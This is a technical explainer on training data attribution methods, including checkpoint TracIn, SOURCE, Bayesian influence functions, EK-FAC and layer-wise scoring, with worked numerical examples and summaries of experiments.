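Pruthi and colleagues replaced TracIn's sum over steps with a sum over saved checkpoints:

score of example i = Σ over checkpoints c of η(c) × Q(c) · G(i, c)

Q(c) · G(i, c) is the dot product of the query's and the example's gradients at checkpoint c, and η(c) is the learning rate in the stretch of training before that checkpoint. If the products at three checkpoints are 30, 10 and −5, and the learning rates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, the score is 3 + 1 − 0.05 = 3.95.

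The formula assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant over that interval. It also assumes that the gradients at the next checkpoint can stand in for those at the step that used the example. This last assumption is the riskiest when the weights are changing quickly, and Barez and colleagues warn that using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate.

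In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training made 270 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 1,000, which is 13,500 steps. Pruthi and colleagues used nine checkpoints, so they needed nine sets of weights and nine query gradients instead of 13,500 of each. The number of example gradients fell from 13.5 million to 450,000. With one checkpoint per pass, as the derivation assumes, the method would need as many example gradients as training, and would reduce only storage and the number of query gradients. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), using several checkpoints takes so many extra resources that researchers often use only the last checkpoint.

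The last checkpoint is a poor choice if you can use only one. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the final checkpoint. By the end the loss is nearly flat, so the gradients are small. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from stretches when the loss was falling quickly. The researchers therefore recommend taking more checkpoints from those stretches and avoiding the very start of training, where the loss fluctuates.

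Scores from different checkpoints also picked out different examples, which the summed score doesn't show. When Pruthi and colleagues used the scores to find mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, those from the 30th checkpoint picked out more deer and frogs, while those from the 150th picked out more trucks. They suggest that the model learns different classes at different times.

Sampling checkpoints also removes some information about the particular run. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that step-by-step TracIn almost always gives two identical examples different scores, because training used them at different steps, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. That shared score is closer to the average over many random data orders, but it cannot show which copy had more effect in this run. The checkpoint version also scores examples that were never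 in the training set, by estimating the effect of training on them at each checkpoint.

### How later training changes an early effect

Unlike the methods that Deng and colleagues compared, TracIn does not carry an example's effect forward to the end of training. Unrolled differentiation does, by applying the chain rule to every step. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the calculation as a recursion. If r is the estimated displacement caused by removing example i, each SGD step changes it to

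new r = (I − ηH) × r + (η/B) × G(i)

where H is the curvature of the batch loss and I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged. The last term applies only if the batch contains the example. In a direction with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the displacement by 0.8, so about 11% remains after ten steps. In a flat direction, all of it remains.

The recursion needs little memory, but it follows only one example or one fixed group at a time. The usual alternative works backwards from the query and can score every example, but it has to store the weights from every step. Bae and colleagues, whose method comes next, knew of no exact calculation for a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

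### SOURCE: treating each segment as uniform

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, a version that needs fewer computing resources. It groups the saved checkpoints into segments and averages the curvature, the example's gradient and the learning rate within each one. It treats these averages as constant throughout the segment, so one formula can replace hundreds or thousands of separate steps.

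The formula is simplest in a single direction of weight space. Suppose a segment has K steps, learning rate η, curvature h and average example gradient g, and the training set has N examples. Multiplying a displacement by 1 − ηh a total of K times is roughly the same as multiplying it once by exp(−ηKh). This gives two quantities for the segment:

S = exp(−ηKh), the share of an earlier displacement that survives the segment

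r = (g/N) × (1 − exp(−ηKh)) / h, the displacement that the example adds during the segment

With three segments, the displacement at the end of training is

S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃

The second and third segments can weaken the effect of the first, while the effect of the third counts in full. Multiplying the result by the query's final gradient gives an estimate of how much the query loss would rise without the example.

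The table shows one segment with 100 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and g/N set to 1. The last column adds 0.1 to the curvature before inverting it. This is called damping and is a common way to stabilise influence functions.

| Curvature | Earlier displacement that survives | Displacement added by SOURCE | Influence function | Damped influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.01% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
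| 0.1 | 37% | 6.32 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 9.52 | 100 | 9.09 |

In the steep direction, SOURCE and the influence function agree, and almost nothing from earlier training remains. In the flattest direction, the influence function is about ten times too large because it assumes the weights have had time to reach their new minimum. Adding up the example's pushes without following what later steps do to them would give 10 in every row.

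Researchers often choose the damping constant by hand, but Bae and colleagues' derivation suggests a value of 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, so a shorter run needs more damping. SOURCE with one segment is therefore roughly a damped influence function that uses averages over the run instead of values from the last checkpoint.

If training consists of three identical segments like the middle row, the displacement at the end is 0.86 + 2.33 + 6.32, or about 9.5. The example had the same gradient in every segment, but the first segment contributes only 9% of the final effect. As training continues, the total approaches the influence function's 10, and the early segments contribute a smaller and smaller share. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved more generally that when SGD settles at a local minimum with a suitably shrinking learning rate, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function,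 apart from a component in perfectly flat directions that can still depend on the history of training.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) summarises SOURCE as assuming that gradients and curvature are stationary and independent within each segment. Neither assumption is strictly true, because the weights keep changing and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Using more segments makes the stationarity assumption safer but requires more computation.

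Bae and colleagues approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. SOURCE then takes as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints. A faster variant averages the weights in each segment first, which multiplies the computation only by the number of segments.

### Accuracy against influence functions

To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues trained models on 100 random subsets, each containing half of the data, with at least five runs per subset. They compared the methods by linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation whose additive assumption Hu and colleagues criticised.

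The tests covered three situations. Some models, including a CIFAR-10 image classifier and a text classifier, had trained almost to convergence on a fixed dataset. Others had stopped after only three passes over data with corrupted values or labels. The last group had trained on one dataset and then another, such as digits rotated by four angles and then digits rotated by a fifth. For this group, the question was how the first dataset affected the final model's results on the second.

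With scores from a single training run, SOURCE had the highest correlation on every task, ahead of influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. With scores averaged over ten runs, it was highest on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was larger for the models whose training stopped early or had two stages, and its scores from one run typically beat the other methods' ten-run averages on those models. Influence functions did better than TracIn on the converged models but worse on the ones that stopped early. This fits the table above, since influence functions overestimate movement in flat directions when training is short.

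Bae and colleagues also removed the examples that each method ranked as most helpful for a correctly classified test image or sentence, then retrained. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples caused more misclassifications than removing those of the other methods, including on CIFAR-10. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), also ran the correlation tests on GPT-2 with 120 million parameters. It reports that several segments usually worked better than one, and that every method did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

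These results are stronger evidence that SOURCE can estimate total effects than that it divides those effects correctly over time. In most of the tests, the researchers removed examples from the whole run, so errors in different segments could offset each other. The exception was the tests on two-stage models, where the researchers removed data from one stage and used only that stage's scores.

### What a cumulative score hides

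Suppose an example lowers the query loss by 5 early in training and raises it by 4 late. Its total is +1, the same as for an example that lowers the loss by 1 and then has no effect. The total may be all that matters to a developer who can only keep an example for the whole run or remove it. But a developer who can change the data halfway through would want to keep the first example early and drop it later.

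The total also depends on when the method measures the effects. If only 37% of the early benefit survives later training, the original 5 shrinks to 1.85. If the harm comes too late to fade, the final effect is 1.85 − 4 = −2.15. The example would then get a negative score from a method that follows the changes to the end of training, but a positive one (5 − 4 = 1) from a method that adds them up as they happen.

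Lee and colleagues warn that opposing contributions from different stages could cancel in this way in TracIn, SOURCE and similar methods. They concede that the total may still accurately measure an example's cumulative effect, but object that it can hide which stage of learning the example affected. SOURCE calculates a separate term for each segment before adding them, so a researcher could report those terms instead. However, each term describes an effect on the final model rather than on the model during that segment.

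### The Bayesian influence function

Lee and colleagues followed influence during training with the Bayesian influence function because, unlike the classical influence function, it works far from a minimum of the loss. They used an estimator that Kreer and colleagues published in 2025.

The calculation starts from a saved checkpoint and repeatedly moves the weights by small amounts. Each move combines a step downhill on the training loss, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise. After each move, the program records the losses on the examples and the query. The influence is the covariance between an example's loss and the query loss, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. If an example's losses at three settings of the weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the query's are 2, 4 and 6, the covariance is +2. If the query's losses are 6, 4 and 2, it is −2.

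The covariance measures influence because giving an example more weight makes settings with a low loss on that example more likely. If the query loss is also low at those settings, the average query loss falls. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the covariance, so negative values in their graphs mean that the example helps. The signs below are reversed, so positive values mean that the example helps.

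EK-FAC requires a lot of initial computation, which is worthwhile when scoring many examples at one checkpoint. The Bayesian method doesn't need this but takes more computation per query, so it suits scoring a few examples at many checkpoints. It can also score every token (a word or part of a word) in a text separately with no extra computation.

Unlike a TracIn contribution, the result describes how the model around a checkpoint would respond if the example had more weight, even if training has not used it yet. Scores from successive checkpoints therefore form a curve, but they do not add up to the example's total effect.

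### Why influence can peak or change sign

Lee and colleagues explain these changes with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models whose loss has many equally good minima. It predicts that, as the amount of data grows, the most probable weights can shift abruptly from one region, called a phase, to another. Halfway through a shift, the probability is split between an old phase U and a new phase V.

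If p is the probability of U, the covariance between the losses on example i and query j splits into two parts:

within phases: p × Cov(U) + (1 − p) × Cov(V)

between phases: p(1 − p) × D(i) × D(j)

Cov(U) and Cov(V) are the covariances within each phase. D(i) is the example's average loss in U minus its average loss in V, and D(j) is the same difference for the query.

Suppose the covariance inside each phase is +0.1, and moving from U to V lowers the example's loss by 2 but raises the query's loss by 1. Then D(i) × D(j) is −2. Before and after the transition, one phase has all the probability, so the influence is +0.1. Halfway through, the between-phase part is 0.25 × −2 = −0.5, so the influence is −0.4. The example appears harmful for a short time even though it is mildly helpful in both phases.

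The between-phase part is largest when the two phases are equally likely, and for examples whose losses differ most between them. The theory therefore predicts peaks during transitions. It also allows longer-lasting changes of sign when the covariances within the two phases differ. However, it describes a probability distribution over weights, whereas a training run follows a single path through them. Lee and colleagues call this the main theoretical limitation of their work.

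### "Dog" and "sparrow"

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on the toy network in which "dog" first helped and later harmed "sparrow". The network had two layers and 50 hidden units, and learned to match eight living things with 15 features. The peaks in influence came when the network's internal representations of two categories, such as mammals and birds, began to separate.

The Bayesian influence function, a formula derived for this type of network, and retraining without "dog" produced similar curves. The researchers chose the Bayesian method's settings for their high correlation with the retraining results, so the method's agreement with the formula is a more independent check than its agreement with retraining.

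In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues removed "dog" for only 100 epochs (passes over the data) at a time. They repeated this with windows starting every 200 epochs and added up the change in loss during each window. Removing "dog" harmed the learning of "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. Both times matched extremes in the influence curve. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier, as expected for a broader distinction.

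This is good evidence that the same example can have opposite effects at different times. But the experiment measured the loss only while "dog" was missing, so it doesn't show how much of each effect remained at the end of training, the quantity SOURCE is meant to estimate.

### Brackets and repeated patterns in Pythia

Lee and colleagues then studied a 14-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They sorted tokens into classes such as opening delimiters, closing delimiters, word endings and induction patterns. In an induction pattern, a pair of tokens from earlier in the text appears again, so a model can predict the second token by copying. The attention heads that learn to do this are called induction heads. The researchers averaged the influence between every pair of classes, using correlations instead of raw covariances,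 which were less stable.

The influence of induction tokens on one another began to change at about step 128. It strengthened over the next 30,000 steps, then appeared to peak and decline. Tigges and colleagues (2024) had found that Pythia models begin to form the circuit for copying at about the same time, and that the circuit also peaks near step 30,000. Researchers who follow the usual advice to skip the start of training could miss the beginning of this change.

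On average, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon hindered each other. One possible reason is that the model first learns what all brackets have in common and later has to tell the two sides apart. When the researchers separated the types of bracket, they found that opening and closing brackets of the same type could still help each other later in training if they were curly, square or angle brackets, but not if they were parentheses.

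The public checkpoints were too far apart to show in detail how induction heads formed, so Lee and colleagues trained the model again and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated tokens rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while influence between the other tokens barely changed. The heads' copying scores began to rise shortly before the influence did, so the influence curve marked the transition but did not predict it.

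### Changing the weight of induction patterns

The Pythia curves show that influence and ability changed together. To test whether timing had a causal effect, Lee and colleagues trained a model with three million parameters for 15,000 steps. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a different 500-step window. In a control run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

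| Window with extra weight (steps) | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed or failed to form properly |
| 2,000–2,500 | Formed much as in the control run, but stayed strong for longer |
| 3,000–3,500 | Formed sooner |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, with a sharp rise during the window |

The earliest heads formed at about step 5,000. In the control run, the influence between induction tokens rose slowly for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that, so extra weight helped when influence was rising quickly. All the runs started from the same weights and used the same data order, so they differed only in timing. This design doesn't show how much the results vary between random seeds.

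The experiment varied the point in training at which a type of example counted more. It did not measure where the useful examples are in the data. A study described later, in the section on single attention heads, found that useful examples for induction heads were spread evenly over training.

### Choosing windows after seeing the curve

The boundaries between windows affect what a researcher finds. Suppose an example's contributions in six equal periods are +2, +2, +1, −1, −2 and −1. A boundary after the third period gives windows of +5 and −4. A boundary after the fifth gives +2 and −1, and three equal windows give +4, 0 and −3. The total is +1 in every case, but a researcher who looks at these values first can choose the boundary that makes the reversal look largest.

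Random error makes the problem worse. If an example's influence never changes but each of 20 windows has an independent 5% chance of showing a false effect, the chance of at least one false effect is 64%. If a researcher picks the highest window and then cites its height as evidence of a critical period, the same error affects both the choice of window and the evidence. Boundaries chosen after seeing the curve can still suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires a new run, or at least data that wasn't used to choose them.

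The studies above differ in how much the influence curve affected where they divided training. Bae and colleagues used three equal segments, or placed the boundary where the dataset changed, so the curve did not affect their choice. Lee and colleagues' toy experiment also used regularly spaced windows, which makes its match with the influence curve more convincing. Lee and colleagues spaced their language-model windows regularly too, and predicted that extra weight would help more when induction tokens helped each other more. But they did not specify in advance how high the influence had to be for the effect to change from harmful to helpful. The turning points at steps 128 and 30,000 in Pythia came from inspecting the curves, and the evidence for them is that they match the earlier study of the copying circuit.

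### Timing experiments and open questions in 2026

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tests on a larger scale whether the best training data changes over time. The researchers used a reference run to find when the model learned each example, then sorted the examples into 100 equal time bins, with separate categories for those learned very early or not at all. They resumed training from different checkpoints and moved ten percentage points of the sampling probability from the very early examples to one bin. Training sped up most when that bin held examples the reference model had learned at around the same stage as the checkpoint. The most useful bins were therefore later ones as training continued, and the range of useful bins widened. Equal bins make it harder to choose boundaries that suit the result, but the experiment measures the value of a whole bin, not of each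 example in it.

Changing the data at one point in training can also change which data comes later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods for scoring an example's use at a single step treat the source of later data as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a prepared dataset, but not when the model's behaviour affects what it trains on next. Replaying the run with the old batches would then miss part of the example's effect.

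A looped transformer is a language model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly before giving an answer. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) splits a TracIn-style score across these repetitions. The resulting scores show whether a training example mainly affects early or late parts of the computation, but not when in training the effect arose.

Even a perfect record of past contributions may not be enough for a developer to choose the next batch of data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) defines the value of a data change as its effect on a chosen measure, given the current checkpoint, the mix of training data and the remaining budget. Data that built an ability may add little once the model has it, and data that has contributed little so far may become useful after the model learns something else. It is still unclear which decisions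 about training data would improve if developers used scores from throughout training instead of from the final model.

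## From 2022: scoring by layers and weight blocks

Scoring a few checkpoints instead of every step doesn't shorten the gradients, which still have one entry for every weight in the model. Researchers can reduce the computation further by grouping the weights, usually by layer. They can score only some layers, which makes each gradient shorter. They can also ignore the curvature between layers, which makes the inverse in the influence function easier to compute even when they score every layer.

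### What restriction saves

To compute a gradient, software runs an example forward through the network to get the loss, then works backwards from the loss one layer at a time, which is called backpropagation. At each layer, it calculates the gradient for that layer's weights and a gradient to pass to the layer before. In a simple linear layer, each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

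The backward pass can stop almost at once if only the last layer's gradient is needed, but it has to go through every later layer to reach the first, although it can skip their weight gradients. In a network of 24 equal layers, the full gradient takes 71 units of work: 24 for the forward pass, 24 for the weight gradients and 23 for passing gradients back. The last layer's gradient alone takes 25 units and the first layer's takes 48. Both gradients are the same size, so they save the same amount of storage, but computing only the last layer's saves twice as much work.

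The saving from skipping weight gradients can be modest in practice. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that builds scores from each layer's inputs and output gradients, so it doesn't need the weight gradients that backpropagation normally produces. On a language model with 410 million parameters, the normal procedure took 7–19% longer than one that skipped the weight gradients.

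### Treating layers as independent

The second saving comes from setting the curvature between blocks to zero. The curvature matrix then has one square block per layer along its diagonal, and software can invert each block separately. With B equal blocks, storage falls by a factor of B and the computation needed to invert the matrix falls by a factor of B². For 24 blocks, these factors are 24 and 576.

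What this leaves out is easiest to see with two weights, each its own block. Suppose the curvature matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the query gradient is (1, 0) and the example gradient is (0, 1). The two calculations are

full curvature: (1, 0) × ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]] × (0, 1) = −1/3

block-diagonal curvature: (1, 0) × [[½, 0], [0, ½]] × (0, 1) = 0

The example directly affects only the second weight, and the query depends only on the first. But the curvature links the two, so when the second weight changes, the first must also change to keep the training loss low, and this makes the model worse on the query. The block-diagonal formula holds the first weight fixed, so the example appears to have no effect.

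The approximation can also give the wrong sign. If the example gradient is (0.4, 1), the block-diagonal score is +0.2, but the full score is about −0.07. The error shrinks when the link between the blocks is weak. If the two off-diagonal 1s are replaced with 0.1, the first example's full score is only −0.025.

Dropping these links also makes it possible to give each layer its own score. In the full formula, the −1/3 combines the query's gradient in one block with the example's gradient in the other, so it can't be assigned to either block alone. The block-diagonal formula has no such terms, so the total is the sum of the layers' scores. A layer's score therefore leaves out effects that arise because one layer adjusts to a change in another.

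### How EK-FAC shrinks each block

Separate blocks are still far too large to build. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, so its curvature block has about 1.8 × 10¹³ entries, or 70 terabytes at four bytes each. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to avoid building the full block.

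EK-FAC relies on the structure of a linear layer's gradient. The gradient of the weight from input c to output r is a(c) × g(r), where a(c) is the value of the input and g(r) is the gradient at the output. The method uses the substitute for H that always has an inverse after damping. In a language model, each entry of this substitute is the average product of two weights' gradients, calculated on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. For a single token, that product splits into an input part and an output part:

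average of [a(c) × a(c′)] × [g(r) × g(r′)]

The older K-FAC method replaces this average of products with a product of two averages, so it needs only one matrix for pairs of inputs and one for pairs of outputs.

| Contents | Numbers for a 1,024 × 4,096 layer |
|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 4.2 million |
| Full curvature block | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| The two K-FAC matrices | 17.8 million |
| The same plus EK-FAC's correction | 22.0 million |

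The replacement is exact only when the two parts are uncorrelated. Suppose a layer has a single weight and the data consists of two equally common examples. The squared input and squared output gradient are both 1 on the first example and both 3 on the second. The true curvature is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4.

EK-FAC corrects part of this error. It uses the two matrices to find perpendicular directions in the layer's weight space, then measures the average squared gradient along each one. In the one-weight case, this gives the correct value of 5. In a larger layer, it still leaves out curvature between directions. To apply the inverse, the program expresses a gradient in these directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus the damping constant, and converts the result back to the original weight coordinates.

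The correction matters in language models because a layer's gradient on a text is a sum over tokens. The curvature grows in proportion to the number of tokens, T, if their gradients are unrelated, and to T² if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues fitted the two matrices as if the tokens were independent, then used the full summed gradients to measure the curvature along each direction.

For this layer, EK-FAC still has to store 5.25 times as many numbers as there are weights. To save memory on their largest models, Grosse and colleagues also divided the curvature within each layer into blocks.

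They checked EK-FAC against the target that Bae and colleagues proposed in 2022, the adjustment to an existing model described in section one. They also tested a plain product of gradients and LiSSA, an older method that approximates the inverse by repeated calculation, often over thousands of steps per query. On small regression and image models and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC agreed with the target about as well as LiSSA and better than the plain product. It was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA for several queries.

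LiSSA does not assume that layers are independent, so the similar results suggest that this assumption was not the main source of error in these tests. This evidence is indirect because LiSSA has its own errors and the tests did not involve retraining.

### The last-layer shortcut

Before methods like EK-FAC reached language models, researchers often scored only the last layer. This saves the most backpropagation and keeps the gradient short, but it works well only if last-layer scores rank examples much as scores from the whole network would. Yeh and colleagues argued that the two rankings often aren't similar, because of the cancellation they had measured in bias parameters.

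Suppose two examples pull a bias by +3 and −3. The bias doesn't move, but if the query's gradient for it is 2, the examples score +6 and −6. Such scores can hide smaller differences elsewhere in the network. Yeh and colleagues expected the same problem in late layers, where the network processes many different examples in similar ways.

They tested this on a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics. For each layer, they calculated the cancellation ratio, which compares the total size of the examples' gradients with the distance the weights moved. They also ranked the training examples with TracIn, removed the most helpful or most harmful ones and retrained the network. If the scores are good, removing the helpful examples should lower the network's output for the correct topic, and removing the harmful ones should raise it.

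| Layer used for scores | Cancellation ratio | Change without helpful examples | Change without harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All four | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The last layer did badly in both tests. Removing the examples it ranked as harmful made the predictions worse. The first layer did slightly better than all the layers together at finding helpful examples and about equally well at finding harmful ones.

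The evidence against using the last layer is stronger than the evidence that cancellation is what makes it perform poorly. Four layers are too few to separate the effect of the ratio from that of everything else that changes with depth. Opposing scores can also be correct. If one of the two examples above were missing, the other would move the bias, at least until later training moved it back. Yeh and colleagues also reported that the average similarity between two examples' gradients rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. That supports the idea of shared processing, but gradients that point in similar directions add up rather than cancel. Vitel and Chhabra dispute that the ratio identifies poor layers.

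### Scores from word embeddings

Yeh and colleagues recommended the first layer instead. In a text classifier, this layer usually stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. The embeddings in the language model BERT-base contain about 23 million weights, but a sentence's gradient is nonzero only for the words it contains, so the product of two sentences' gradients can be computed from only the words they share.

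The score is a sum over shared words, so it also shows which words link two examples. In one pair of online comments that Yeh and colleagues compared, the word "lazy" accounted for more than four-fifths of the score. When they compared the same training comment with a different test comment, "end" accounted for about nine-tenths. The gradient for a word passes back through all the later layers and depends on how the word is used, so the method does more than count matches. For example, the gradient for "not" in a simple negation was unlike the gradient for "not" in "not only".

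The researchers tested the method on BERT models that classified toxic comments and news topics. On toxic comments, removing examples scored as helpful using the first layer lowered the output for the correct class by an average of 0.100, compared with 0.013 using the last layer. On news topics, the figures were 0.166 and 0.021.

Word matching explains some of this advantage. A simpler score multiplied a standard measure of word overlap by the similarity of the two examples' errors. It achieved drops of 0.067 and 0.090. On a third task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, overlap did not help, but the first layer still did much better than the last.

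Two sentences with no ordinary words in common can still receive a score through the markers BERT adds at the start and end of every text. To test this, the researchers ranked only the 5,000 training comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment. The first layer again did better than the last, but only when the researchers kept the embeddings fixed during training. When the embeddings could change, removing the examples that any of the methods chose had no effect on the prediction.

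Yeh and colleagues limited their claim about the last layer to classifiers in which all layers are trained. They noted that it may not hold for models that generate text, or when only the last layer is trained.

### Influence by layer in a 52-billion-parameter model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues scored only the MLP weights in four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, because these weights make up most of a transformer and earlier work had traced factual knowledge to them. They acknowledged that they probably missed some patterns of influence as a result.

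The calculation still involves attention when the attention weights are left out, because the gradients of earlier MLP layers pass back through the attention layers. But the method treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can't score an example for changing which parts of a text the model attends to.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers took 50 queries and the 500 highest-scoring training texts for each. On average, the influence was split roughly equally among the lower, middle and upper layers, so scoring only the last layer would miss most of it. Individual queries may still be uneven, because a query whose influence lies entirely in the lower layers and one whose influence lies entirely in the upper layers would balance out in the average.

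Individual queries and texts did have distinctive patterns. The lower and upper layers tended to pick out texts with similar wording, and the middle layers texts with related but more abstract content. The choice of layer can therefore change the kind of example a researcher finds as well as the accuracy of the ranking. The averages describe only texts with high total scores, so they may leave out a text with a large positive score in one layer and a large negative score in another.

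Each layer's score can be divided further by token, because the layer's gradient is a sum over the tokens in the training text. Grosse and colleagues found the token scores useful for locating the relevant part of a text, but could learn little from the sign of a single token's score. A token's score also depends on the surrounding text, so it does not measure the effect of deleting that token.

### Attention weights and fine-tuned models

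Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared MLP and attention weights directly in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. They found that MLP weights played a larger part in the scores in proportion to their number, and suggested using only those weights in large models as a practical compromise. This supports giving MLP layers priority when memory is limited. Attention weights may still matter for some queries, especially those about copying, which depends on particular attention heads.

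The main aim was to trace a fine-tuned model's output to its original training data. This is difficult when fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for example when a developer turns a language model into a classifier. The loss on an original training text is then meaningless for the new model, so the text's gradient can't be computed from the final weights.

Bao and colleagues connected the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the weights near their earlier values, with a penalty of strength α on the squared distance. Up to a constant factor, the influence of an original example is

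Q(fine-tuned)ᵀ × (H(fine-tuned) + αI)⁻¹ × H(original)⁻¹ × G(i, original)

The two rightmost factors give the example's effect on the original weights, and the factor to their left gives how much of that effect remains after fine-tuning. In a direction with fine-tuning curvature h, the share that remains is α/(h + α). If α is 1, half of the effect remains where h is 1, and a tenth remains where h is 9.

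The formula needs two inverse curvature matrices. EK-FAC makes both easier to compute, but it also introduces errors into both because it ignores the links between layers. The penalty is also an assumption added after training, and the developer may not have used one.

### Learning how much each block should count

A plain sum gives every block's score the same weight. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) asked whether some blocks should count more. They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by gradually removing noise, on artworks. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, and divided those matrices into 128 groups.

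For each group, they computed scores from its gradients alone and measured their accuracy by linear datamodeling score, the correlation Bae and colleagues used to test SOURCE. Groups in two of the later blocks, which enlarge the image representation, averaged about 0.056, much higher than groups elsewhere. The final matrices of the attention layers also gave more accurate scores than the matrices that determine where attention goes. But the same method reached 0.227 on this dataset when it used all the groups, so even the better groups did poorly alone.

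Li and colleagues then gave each block a non-negative weight and multiplied its score by that weight before adding. They had no correct answers to learn from, so they used the method's own rankings. Starting from the scores of all training examples for a query, the program

1. selects the k highest-scoring examples;
2. divides their average score by the overall size of all the scores;
3. changes the block weights to increase this ratio, then selects the top k again.

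Suppose one block gives four examples the scores 4, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives them 2, 2, −2 and −2. With equal weights, the totals are 6, 2, −2 and −2. For k = 1, the ratio is 0.87, which is 6 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared totals (6.93). Using only the first block raises the ratio to 1. The program therefore gives more weight to blocks that make a few examples stand out. The block scores don't change while the weights are being learned, so learning them typically takes less than a minute.

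A block could also make the wrong examples stand out, so the table gives linear datamodeling scores for queries that were not used to learn the weights. TRAK and LoGRA, described below, shorten gradients by random projection.

| Model and data | Method | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet photographs | TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | TracIn | 0.097 | 0.176 |
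| | TRAK | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-103 | TracIn | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| | TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 |
| | LoGRA | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 |

The learned weights helped every method. EK-FAC already adjusts each direction for curvature, yet it gained about as much on GPT-2 as TracIn did, so its curvature estimate had missed some useful differences between layers. The correlations remained low even with the weights, and the methods ranked differently on another test. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 for one more step on each query's top 128 examples, those chosen by TRAK helped more than those chosen by EK-FAC, with or without the weights.

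The best weights also depend on what the researcher wants to explain. In a synthetic set of 600 images, Li and colleagues knew which training images shared a generated image's subject, style or background. With equal weights, 19.4% of the ten top-ranked images shared the generated image's subject. Weights learned for subjects raised this to 50.6%, but reduced the share with the same style from 61.8% to 30.6%. The prompts used to learn the weights did not include the subjects and styles tested.

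When a layer's scores are multiplied by a learned weight, the total no longer estimates the change in the query loss, so it is useful for ranking examples but not for predicting the size of an effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are fitted to the rankings of an attribution method and inherit some of its biases.

### Random projection and masking

Random projection shortens gradients without requiring a choice of layers. It replaces each long gradient with a few random mixtures of its entries. Suppose an example's gradient is (3, 1) and the query's is (2, −1), so their dot product is 6 − 1 = 5. Adding the two entries of each gradient gives 4 and 1, with a product of 4. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 2 and 3, with a product of 6. These two products average to 5, the original dot product. Averaging over enough random mixtures can approximate the dot product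 of the full gradients.

If the two weights belong to different layers, however, the layers' separate scores of 6 and −1 cannot be recovered from either product, because the projection has mixed the layers. Projecting each layer separately keeps the layer scores apart but still hides the individual weights. TRAK projects the whole gradient and then estimates the curvature among the mixtures. LoGRA projects each layer's inputs and output gradients separately.

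With 64 mixtures on each side, an example's gradient for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 entries instead of 4.2 million. The two curvature matrices shrink from 17.8 million entries to 8,192. Each example still needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so projection mainly reduces storage and the computation needed for comparisons and curvature.

Masking keeps a random selection of the original entries and ignores the rest. In the example above, keeping one weight and doubling its product gives either 12 or −2, which also average 5 but are much further from it than 4 and 6. The advantage is that each remaining entry still belongs to a known weight. This matters for AdamW because, as Liu and colleagues explain, its rescaling of each weight's update has to happen before entries are mixed, and a mask lets software rescale only the selected entries.

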